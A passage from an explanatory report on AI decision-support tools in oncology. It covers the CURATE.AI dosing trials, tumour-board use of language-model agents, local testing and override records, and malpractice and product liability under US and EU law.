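The protocol for a small trial of the system, by Tan, Teo and colleagues (2021), in *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, explains the method. Patients took capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, in three-week cycles, in most cases with a second drug. Their doctors varied the capecitabine dose from cycle to cycle, and a laboratory measured a tumour marker, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows. CURATE.AI then fitted a quadratic curve to each patient's results:

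*y* = *ad*² + *bd* + *c*

Here *d* is the dose in one cycle and *y* is the percentage change in the marker over that cycle. The curve has three unknown numbers (*a*, *b* and *c*), so the software needs results from at least three different doses. If the curve is U-shaped, its lowest point is at *d* = −*b*/(2*a*), which is the dose with the largest predicted fall in the marker.

Suppose a patient's marker falls by 5% at 60% of the standard dose, by 20% at 80% and by 15% at the full dose. A quadratic curve through these points predicts the largest fall, about 21%, at 85% of the standard dose. If the laboratory had measured a fall of 22% at the full dose, the recommended dose would have been 93%. A quadratic curve passes exactly through any three points like these, so the fit does not show how large the measurement errors are. A fourth or fifth result helps to estimate them. The order of the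 doses can also mislead, because if the tumour became resistant during the third cycle, the software would attribute the weaker effect to that cycle's dose.

The trial therefore limited the doses the software could recommend. The doctor set a permitted range for each patient, within 50% to 100% of the standard dose, and could change it as the patient's condition changed. If no dose in the range was suitable, the software made no recommendation and the doctor followed standard care. After a severe side effect (other than one affecting the blood), the next recommended dose had to be lower. The doctor could also reject a recommendation or prescribe a dose outside the range.

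Such limits protect the patient even when the curve is wrong, and a doctor can check in seconds that a dose falls within them. They protect better against overdosing than underdosing, because half the standard dose may be too little to control the cancer.

### What 97% acceptance means

*Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* (Jammoul, Ajibuwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial's results, which appeared in 2025. Ten patients with advanced cancer took part, and clinicians accepted 35 of 36 recommended doses, or 97.2%. Only 11 of the 36 doses came from a completed curve, and those were for three patients. The team presumably proposed the other 25 to collect data. A doctor who accepted one of those agreed to try it, but did not necessarily agree that it was the best dose.

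NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025) reports that some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. The protocol compared their doses with the maximum dose in every cycle. Since the software could not recommend more than the standard dose, its advice could only match or lower the total. Doctors often reduce capecitabine anyway, because many patients cannot tolerate the maximum.

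The size of the dose reduction for another CURATE.AI patient, an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer, depended heavily on the comparison used. Blasiak, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient*, followed his treatment with the drug ibrutinib for two years. The total recommended dose was 22.3% below the standard dose, but only 11.6% below the standard dose adjusted for what he could tolerate.

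His doctors used the software in 23 of 26 treatment cycles and accepted its advice in 22 of those 23. They did not use it in the first cycle, when they considered only one starting dose suitable, or in two cycles after he caught COVID-19. They rejected its advice once, after raising his maximum tolerated dose, which made the recommendation out of date. From cycle 14 onwards, the recommended dose mostly matched the standard dose adjusted for his tolerance, so the doctors could accept the advice without changing his treatment much.

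A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it properly. If 3% of a tool's recommendations are bad and doctors reject exactly those, they accept 97%. If 30% are bad and doctors reject only one in ten of those, they still accept 97%, but 27 of every 100 patients receive a bad dose. To tell these situations apart, a hospital needs to know what doctors would have prescribed without the software and whether they notice errors planted in a test.

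Tan and colleagues planned to use acceptance more modestly, treating a rate above 70% as a sign that a randomised trial was feasible. All the patients in the 2025 trial had CURATE.AI, so the trial cannot show whether the lower doses reduced side effects, whether they let any cancers grow sooner, or whether doctors would have made the same reductions unaided. The protocol included no planned statistical analysis of benefit or side effects. Some of the researchers hold patents on related technology or shares in a company that licenses it, which is another reason for an independent trial. NUS Medicine says larger randomised trials will follow.

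Doctors who know the system want that evidence too. Vijayakumar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 12 doctors and medical students about it. The interviewees were generally positive, but wanted trials across different treatments and insisted on keeping the final say. One said that the doctor must understand the basis of a recommendation as well as make the decision.

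### How a tumour board should handle a prediction

Maria's board has a harder task than a doctor checking a dose. The model's 34% concerns which drug to give, and no permitted range limits the harm from a wrong choice. The board should first check the facts the prediction depends on, because debating a drug is pointless if the laboratory tested the wrong tissue.

A case discussed at a 2026 conference of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) illustrates this. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) describes a 34-year-old Vietnamese woman with rectal cancer. Her first pathology report said that the tumour's system for repairing mismatched DNA was working. A revised report said that it was deficient, which made immunotherapy an option. Software given only the first report would have used incorrect information, and nothing in its output would have revealed the mistake.

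The pathologist should confirm that the sample is Maria's and came from the liver tumour, that the laboratory used the method the model was built for, and that no later report has replaced the one in the system. The board then compares the model's drug with guidelines and with the grade of any evidence linking it to her tumour. The guidelines support docetaxel, and the prediction has no evidence grade. Next, someone searches for a clinical trial. If one offers the model's drug, Maria should probably take it there rather than off-label, because the trial will monitor her closely and her result will help later patients.

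These checks often don't give a simple yes or no. A drug may match the tumour well but be too dangerous for a patient who spends most of the day in bed. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise such cases. It used 500 fictional lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. The models had to label each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking information. "Partially supported" meant that the evidence favoured the drug but an oncologist had to review something about the patient first.

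The models missed 83% to 100% of the partially supported cases. With the most accurate instructions, GPT-4o labelled 31 of these 60 cases as fully supported and the other 29 as unsupported. Some patients would therefore have received a drug without the necessary review, while others would have lost a reasonable option. A rule-based program recognised 93% of these cases, but the same team wrote both the rules and the cases, and the language models dated from 2024. Two oncologists who labelled 50 of the cases also disagreed, mainly about whether there was enough information and whether the treatment was the best choice for the patient.

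A board can use the four labels without any software. It should treat a case as lacking information if the record omits the cancer's stage, the patient's general fitness, earlier treatments or confirmation of the test result. Ashrafi and colleagues class all four of these details as critical.

The board should also record disagreement, because a consensus recommendation of the kind *MTBBench* (2025) describes can hide it. If two of eight members would have chosen differently, Maria's oncologist needs to know, since Maria's preferences may reasonably decide a close question. The invented record below covers her case.

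| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Board's choice before seeing the prediction | Clinical trial, or docetaxel if she is not eligible |
| Software's output | Undetermined. 34% for the off-label drug, 12% for docetaxel |
| Final recommendation | Unchanged |
| Reason for not following the model's ranking | No trial of the drug in lung cancer, and few similar patients in the validation data |
| Dissent | One member would offer the drug if docetaxel fails |
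| Next review | First scan, in about eight weeks |

### Watson for Oncology and the problem with agreement

Some software proposes a treatment plan to the board instead of predicting response from gene activity. The best-known early example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with help from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering and sold to hospitals in several countries. In 2018, doctors in Bengaluru, India, reported that its recommendations agreed with their tumour board's in 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases. The same year, the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the training had relied on small numbers of invented cases. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

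The 93% figure is compatible with the unsafe recommendations because many cases have a standard answer that any competent system will find, and a high average can hide serious mistakes in the rest. A system trained on one group of experts may also agree with another group simply because both groups were taught the same things, including any errors.

Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a board and the software each choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 patients. If they make their mistakes in different patients, they agree on only 60. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but it is far more useful in the second, because every disagreement shows that one of them has made a mistake.

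### Language models and agents

Researchers now study language models, but they still mostly measure agreement. One of the most thorough studies is *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026). It describes HemaGuide, a blood-cancer agent developed in Heidelberg that combines a language model with other tools. HemaGuide reads the case documents, classifies the case, and consults treatment flowcharts, more than 2,000 earlier board cases or databases of mutations. It then writes a recommendation with reasons.

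In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the relevant guidelines and asked it what treatment patients should have after surgery. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested several models on cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two smaller models that run on a hospital's own computers.

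| System | Cases | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HemaGuide, Heidelberg | 64 | Board | 83% |
| HemaGuide, Munich | 555 | Board | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | German guidelines | 70% |
| Several models, liver, bile duct and pancreas | 107 | Board | About 60–70% |
| gemma-3-12b, head and neck | 17 | Board, on whether to aim for a cure | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b, head and neck | 17 | Board, on whether to aim for a cure | 59% |

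These percentages are hard to compare because each study defined agreement differently. In the liver, bile-duct and pancreas study, the board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time. The standard for HemaGuide was stricter, with points for the drugs, the aim of treatment and the adjustment to the patient. But the Munich test excluded 150 cases, 87 of them for missing diagnostic information, and a hospital would need the software to recognise such cases too.

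In about half of its disagreements with the boards, HemaGuide recommended a different drug combination that guidelines also allow. Zoller and colleagues found invented facts in only 2 of 664 cases. Access to reliable sources seems to matter a great deal, since the same kind of language model without any tools matched the board in none of 15 test cases. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* similarly found that a general model with access to guidelines agreed with the board more often than a medical model without them, although the two models differed in other ways.

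GPT-5.4 and the human board each followed the guidelines fully in 21 of 30 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, only the model did in four, and only the board did in another four. Some of the board's departures may have been justified by facts about the patient.

The model's answers also varied when Krollmann and colleagues repeated the question. Of 90 single answers, 14 (16%) departed from the guidelines in a major way. Six recommended too much treatment, six too little, and two gave no clear answer. Taking the majority of three answers didn't reduce the problem, as 5 of the 30 final recommendations (17%) still had a major departure. The model did best on stage I disease, with 10 of 10 cases correct, and worst on stage IV, with neither of the two cases correct. Two cases are too few to show how well it handles stage IV disease, but that is the stage patients like Maria have.

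Anyone who knows the patient would easily catch some errors. In *When AI joins the table*, a study of sarcoma cases, a model wrongly assumed that a patient had already had surgery and recommended radiotherapy to follow it. Omissions are harder to notice, because a board that reads only a summary cannot know what was left out. In *Demo*, Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) built an agent at Microsoft that summarises patients' histories for molecular boards. It captured 94% of the most important information, counting partial matches.

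Software can also help find what people have overlooked. In the head and neck study, one model flagged a CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. This may be the best use of such systems for now, because a doctor can check such a suggestion by opening the scan report.

Evidence that agents improve patients' treatment is still missing. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe an agent based on GPT-4 that reached correct conclusions 91% of the time, but in only 20 cases. They found no large prospective studies with patient outcomes. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) adds that tests should examine not only agreement with guidelines but also whether the system spots reasons not to give a drug, and whether it refers the case to a person when the evidence is weak or conflicting.

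### Testing a tool locally

A hospital should test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it. The cheapest test is to run the model on old records and compare its predictions with how those patients responded to the drugs they received. This can reveal poor calibration or data in the wrong format, but old records are often tidier than the ones that reach a busy clinic.

The next step is silent running, in which the software makes predictions for current patients but nobody who treats them sees the output. HemaGuide's Heidelberg test ran this way for a month. The software processed each case the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing the result. Silent running can measure, without any risk to patients, how often the software fails to produce an answer and how often its answer differs from the board's decision.

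It can't show how clinicians will react to the output, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that their reactions are a serious risk. A hospital could therefore hold practice meetings with old cases and plant a few errors, such as a swapped sample or a drug that the patient's kidneys could not tolerate. If the board misses most of them, it needs a better procedure before the software goes live.

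The first real use should be small. *A Leadership Playbook for Responsible AI Adoption*, from ACCC, an association of US community cancer centres, describes programmes that begin with one physician or a small team. Larger centres have built more formal systems. Memorial Sloan Kettering uses an information sheet for each model, a risk assessment and a tool for managing the model over its lifetime, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (2025).

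The hospital also has to repeat the tests when the software changes. A vendor may replace the language model inside a product without changing how the screen looks. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* warns against treating the models it tested as interchangeable. Experts rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking's recommendations well but gave far more low ratings to those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

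### Recording overrides and deciding when to stop

An override is useful to the hospital only if someone records the reason. If the doctors using CURATE.AI had recorded only that they rejected one dose in 23, nobody could have told whether the software had made a mistake. They also recorded that the patient's limit had changed after the software made its recommendation, which suggests that the limit should be updated before the software recommends a dose.

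A short list of reasons for an override works better than an empty box, which busy doctors tend to fill with "clinical judgement". The list might include wrong or outdated input, a patient unlike those in the validation data, stronger evidence for another treatment, another illness, and the patient's own choice. Repeated overrides for wrong input point to a fault in the data supply, but overrides because patients declined the drug are not evidence against the prediction. The record should also include the board's provisional choice, as in Maria's case.

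Someone then has to follow what happens to the patients, including those whose doctors overrode the software. For each patient, the hospital needs to record the treatment given, the first scan result, any serious side effects and survival. The hospital can't tell from these records whether a particular override was right, as explained in an earlier section, but it can use them to detect that the predictions are going wrong.

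The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the model. Some events justify suspending it at once, such as a sample mix-up, an unannounced change of model version or a new laboratory method. Poor predictions take longer to detect. If 50 patients take a drug and the model gave each a 34% chance of responding, about 17 should respond. The table shows two possible rules for suspending the model.

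| Suspend the model if | Chance of suspending it when the true rate is 34% | Chance of suspending it when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer respond | 2% | 58% |
| 12 or fewer respond | 9% | 81% |

The second rule is probably better, because suspending a good model for a few months does less harm than relying on a bad one. Both rules need 50 patients, so a hospital that treats 25 such patients a year would wait two years for an answer. Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results. A hospital that checks the figures after every few patients instead of once needs stricter limits, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

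These tasks need named people with time to do them. Professional guidance is more general, but it supports keeping humans responsible. ESMO asked 20 experts to draw up its *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025). ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* says the guidance treats tools for clinicians separately from tools for patients. The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice* reports that ESMO's president, Fabrice André, said the guidance embraces AI while "upholding clinical responsibility".

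ASCO's own principles, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, put more of the burden on companies. According to The ASCO Post's *ASCO Sets Six Guiding Principles for AI in Oncology*, developers should take responsibility for their AI systems and the decisions those systems make. Institutions should have policies that protect the autonomy of clinicians and patients, and AI should not replace sensitive conversations that need a person. A hospital could apply these principles by requiring the vendor to report faults and model changes, naming a clinician who can suspend the tool, and leaving the discussion of Maria's options to her oncologist.

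### Hospitals without a specialist board

Many hospitals have no molecular tumour board. Zoller and colleagues note that outside large centres, one or two doctors may cover every kind of blood cancer, and that the number of sequencing results is growing faster than specialist boards can review them. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Oncology* suggests that AI could bring the work of such boards to smaller centres.

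Some evidence supports this. In a simulated test with 30 complex cases, trainee doctors working alone matched the tumour board about 60% of the time, and trainees who used HemaGuide came close to senior physicians. However, the trainees worked at a university hospital, and the test cases came from two large German centres with access to nearly every treatment. A small hospital would have little use for a recommendation of a drug or trial it cannot offer.

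Better software only partly makes up for a lack of specialists at small hospitals. In one test, HemaGuide's flowcharts alone were enough for all of the standard cases but only 20% of the complex ones. A doctor without specialist colleagues can usually handle standard cases from a guideline, and needs help most with complex cases, where simple tools often fail and mistakes are hardest to spot.

A small hospital could sensibly treat locally when an approved drug matches a confirmed mutation in the patient's cancer, and send other cases to an outside board that meets by video. Software could prepare the summary and flag missing results, with a local doctor checking the summary against the records. A prediction from a learned model like Maria's should also go to the outside board, because a small hospital will rarely have enough similar patients to test it.

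Remote review takes some time, and the hospital needs an agreement on how quickly the board will answer. But it can spare patients a transfer. The Vietnamese woman's doctors had advised her to move to a cancer centre in Hanoi, and she refused so that she could stay near her two young children. An outside board could have reviewed the revised pathology report and advised her doctors on whether they could safely give immunotherapy locally.

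## Who answers for the decision

If Maria's treatment in the United States went badly, she would most likely sue the oncologist who signed the prescription. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US malpractice law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI was involved. Software vendors have faced limited liability, and hospitals may share liability, depending on the facts. In the European Union, a directive that applies from 9 December 2026 makes developers liable for defective software even if they were not negligent.

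### Four cases under US negligence law

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent specialist, and that this caused her injury. Other doctors usually testify about that standard. A bad outcome isn't enough to prove negligence. If the chance of response is 34%, about two in three such patients will not respond. No US appellate court seems to have ruled on an oncologist's use of a drug-response prediction, so the likely results below follow from general principles, which vary by state.

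Suppose guidelines allow two chemotherapies, and the oncologist follows a model that favours the worse one because its developer swapped the labels, as happened at Duke. A claim against the oncologist would probably fail, because the treatment was a recognised one and the oncologist could not have seen the fault. The claim would be much stronger if the oncologist had missed a visible error, such as a report that named the wrong biopsy.

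In another case, the model is right and the oncologist rejects its advice. Maria receives docetaxel, and the cancer grows. The oncologist has a strong defence in having followed the guidelines. Maria would also struggle to prove causation, because the usual test is whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury, and 34% is less than half. Some states instead compensate patients for a lost chance. If a court valued the full loss at $500,000 and accepted both of the model's estimates, she could claim 34% − 12% = 22% of it, or $110,000. Her lawyers would first have to convince the judge that the estimates were reliable. The model's thin validation, which justified rejecting its prediction, would make that harder.

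The oncologist probably takes the greatest legal risk when following a prediction that conflicts with guidelines. US doctors may prescribe drugs off-label, but if Maria's oncologist skipped docetaxel because of the 34%, an expert witness could say that no competent colleague would have done so. The defence would need support beyond the prediction, such as a trial of the drug, the tumour board's agreement, or a record that Maria understood what she was giving up. Courts have not yet decided how much a model's output counts as a reason to depart from guidelines.

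An oncologist who never consults an available model is probably not negligent for now, because competent oncologists don't generally use one. Failing to order a mutation test that guidelines recommend, however, could well be negligent. Even so, following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Washington State's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1974 about eye doctors who had not tested a young patient for glaucoma. Courts have rarely gone that far in medicine, but they would have a reason to if a cheap prediction tool had improved survival in trials.

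### What mock jurors decided

Many malpractice claims never reach a jury, so researchers present invented cases to members of the public. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an online study of 2,000 US adults, who each read one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard drug dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in all four scenarios.

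Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that study participants blamed doctors less for giving standard care if the AI had recommended it. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose gained no such protection. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that participants also supported doctors who followed the AI's nonstandard advice. A real jury might be less lenient, because it would hear experts defend the standard dose. The study did not test cases where doctors received no AI advice.

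*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues on missed diagnoses. In one version, a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
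| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and it rarely misses one | 34% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, but many of its alarms are false | 49% |

Rejecting a correct alarm made the radiologist look worse, but evidence about false alarms removed the effect. Doctors therefore have a practical reason to want a tool's error rates on record.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a case in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI, 53% did. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants presumably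 took the extra reading as a sign of care. A tumour board that writes down its own choice before opening the software's report might get similar credit.

These results apply only partly to cancer drugs. The participants knew the AI had been right because the bleed was on the scan, but Maria's lawyers could not show a jury that the other drug would have worked.

### The developer and the label in US law

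A patient can also sue the developer over a defective product, usually by arguing that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. State courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, federal law has protected makers of devices with full premarket approval from many state-law claims, but generally not makers of devices cleared for their similarity to an older product.

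Many developers state on the label that the clinician makes the final decision. This shifts the most responsibility to the clinician when the label also contains a real warning. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the developer warns on the label that it never validated the model in lung cancer, an oncologist who ignores the warning takes on much of the responsibility. A statement that "the clinician decides" gives the oncologist nothing to act on by itself, so it should not excuse a developer whose training data had swapped labels. Courts have not settled this point for machine-learning models.

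Contracts may matter more than labels in practice. In the panel discussion that Gallagher reported on, Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a US network of cancer practices, said the network's recent contract with Anthropic places no liability on the vendor. He expects such terms to shift risk to practices and clinicians. A contract like this does not remove a patient's right to sue the vendor, but a practice that compensates her may be unable to recover any of the money from the vendor.

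### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026, while older models stay under the previous rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One failed treatment does not make Maria's model defective, since the model gave her only a 34% chance. Swapped data labels probably would make it defective, and so might estimates that are far too high for patients like her. Courts must consider the product's label and instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A developer can foresee that a busy board will favour the top-ranked drug, so a label telling doctors to decide for themselves would not settle whether the model is defective.

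The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If Maria presented a plausible case, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its validation data. The court would presume a defect if the company refused, or if she showed that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the model was so complex that proof was excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. DataGuidance notes that she would not have to explain how the AI works to establish this difficulty. The company could still try to rebut each presumption.

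If the oncologist had also missed an obvious warning, the company would still owe Maria full compensation under the directive, although national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital. No contract can limit what the company owes her. A developer therefore cannot reduce its liability to a patient by arguing that the clinician decides, even when the clinician made a mistake.

The directive can also apply to hospitals, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that wrote its own model could escape most duties under the AI Act but still be liable for defects even if it was not negligent. One that substantially modified a purchased model without the company's consent might be treated the same way. However, the directive covers a product's first use only if it occurs "in the course of a commercial activity",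 and courts will have to decide whether publicly funded treatment qualifies.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written in late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, 12 states as having drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the new rules apply there from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

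In a state that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive where they can. National laws will also differ. Germany lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland does not. A developer might well use that defence if its model failed in a kind of patient nobody had studied.

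### What hospitals owe their patients

US hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, and in many states they are also liable for their own carelessness in choosing and maintaining equipment. A patient could argue that the hospital never tested the model locally, or that its override records had shown the same fault for months. In the EU, the AI Act will also require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee the software.

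US hospitals that receive federal health funds must also not discriminate through such software by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use inputs that measure those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban such inputs, some of which, such as age, can be medically relevant. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the rule covers algorithms and software regulated as devices.

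The duties to identify and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025 and still apply. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only to the extent that they defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The US health department, HHS, confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age, disability and the other grounds.

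A hospital could complete the required search and still overlook an unfair model. ArteraAI Prostate does not use race as an input, yet African American patients in its low-risk group had about three times the risk of other patients in that group. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools. A careful hospital would therefore compare results between patient groups as well as check the inputs.

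### What to tell the patient

Before treatment, some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Neither standard clearly requires a doctor to mention every calculation. The case for telling Maria about the prediction is strongest if it changes the advice she receives, because she cannot judge an offer of an off-label drug without knowing that the offer rests on a barely tested model.

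In Britain, a doctor must explain material risks and reasonable alternatives, but a 2023 Supreme Court ruling lets doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Maria's oncologist might therefore not have to mention a drug that the board had sensibly rejected.

Laws that specifically address disclosing AI to patients cover only some places and uses. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to help recommend a diagnosis or treatment. A California law in force since January 2025 covers messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, but exempts those that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. It would not apply to a response score that an oncologist explains in person. The EU's AI Act, as described earlier, generally doesn't require hospitals to tell patients about AI in medical devices.

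Explanations also matter to patients. In the UK survey by Colliver and colleagues, 36% of respondents were unsure about AI assistance in their treatment or unwilling to accept it, and 61% said a clear explanation of how it works would make it more acceptable. Comfort with AI-assisted diagnosis rose from 32% among people who reported no understanding of AI to 93% among those who reported a good one. Explanations may have caused some of this difference, but people who already like AI may also read more about it.

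Maria's oncologist could tell her that software had used the activity of her tumour's genes to estimate about a one-in-three chance that a drug for another cancer would shrink her tumours. The oncologist should add that the software marked the result as undetermined, and that its developers had tested it on only nine patients with lung cancer who had already received immunotherapy. Maria should also hear that the board recommends a trial instead, but that one member would offer her the drug if docetaxel failed.

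### Blame for faults that clinicians cannot detect

Many doctors object that "the clinician decides" makes them answer for faults they cannot find. An oncologist cannot inspect the training data or recalculate a score from 15,000 genes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If only the doctor who signs is responsible, the developer has less reason to look for its own mistakes.

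Negligence law is fairer to doctors than this objection suggests, since courts judge them by what a competent doctor could have done. But if the oncologist acted reasonably and the developer's liability is uncertain, the patient may receive no compensation. Even a doctor who wins may have spent years defending the case.

Patients need one person who answers for the whole decision. In the Duke trials, each group of reviewers assumed that another had checked the models. An oncologist who is named as responsible has a reason to question a strange result, and Maria knows whom to ask about it. Johnetta Blakely protects patients in this way because she considers herself responsible for any order in her name.

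Both arguments can be right, because the oncologist can be responsible for explaining and defending the choice of treatment while whoever could have prevented the error pays compensation. The table shows one possible division of these responsibilities, which goes further than current US law.

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels in the training data | Developer | Developer |
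| Unannounced change of model version | Developer | Developer |
| Sample from the wrong patient | Laboratory | Laboratory or its hospital |
| No time or training to review predictions | Hospital | Hospital |
| Use despite a clear warning that the model does not suit the patient | Oncologist | Oncologist's insurer or hospital |

If payment depends on fault, someone still has to identify the fault, which can take years of litigation. Under another proposal, often called enterprise liability, the hospital would compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the developer where appropriate. This would spare Maria the search for the right defendant, but it would work poorly if hospitals kept signing contracts that exempt the developer from liability. Sweden and some other countries go further and compensate patients for many avoidable treatment injuries without requiring them to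 prove negligence. These schemes pay patients more reliably, but they need other ways to make developers and hospitals improve.

Lawmakers disagree about whether to make AI developers easier or harder to sue. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. In the US, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025, a bill that would shield developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish how it works and where it fails. Publication would help oncologists avoid known weaknesses. But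 it would not cover faults the developer had not noticed, and a patient injured by one could be left with a claim only against a doctor who had done nothing wrong.
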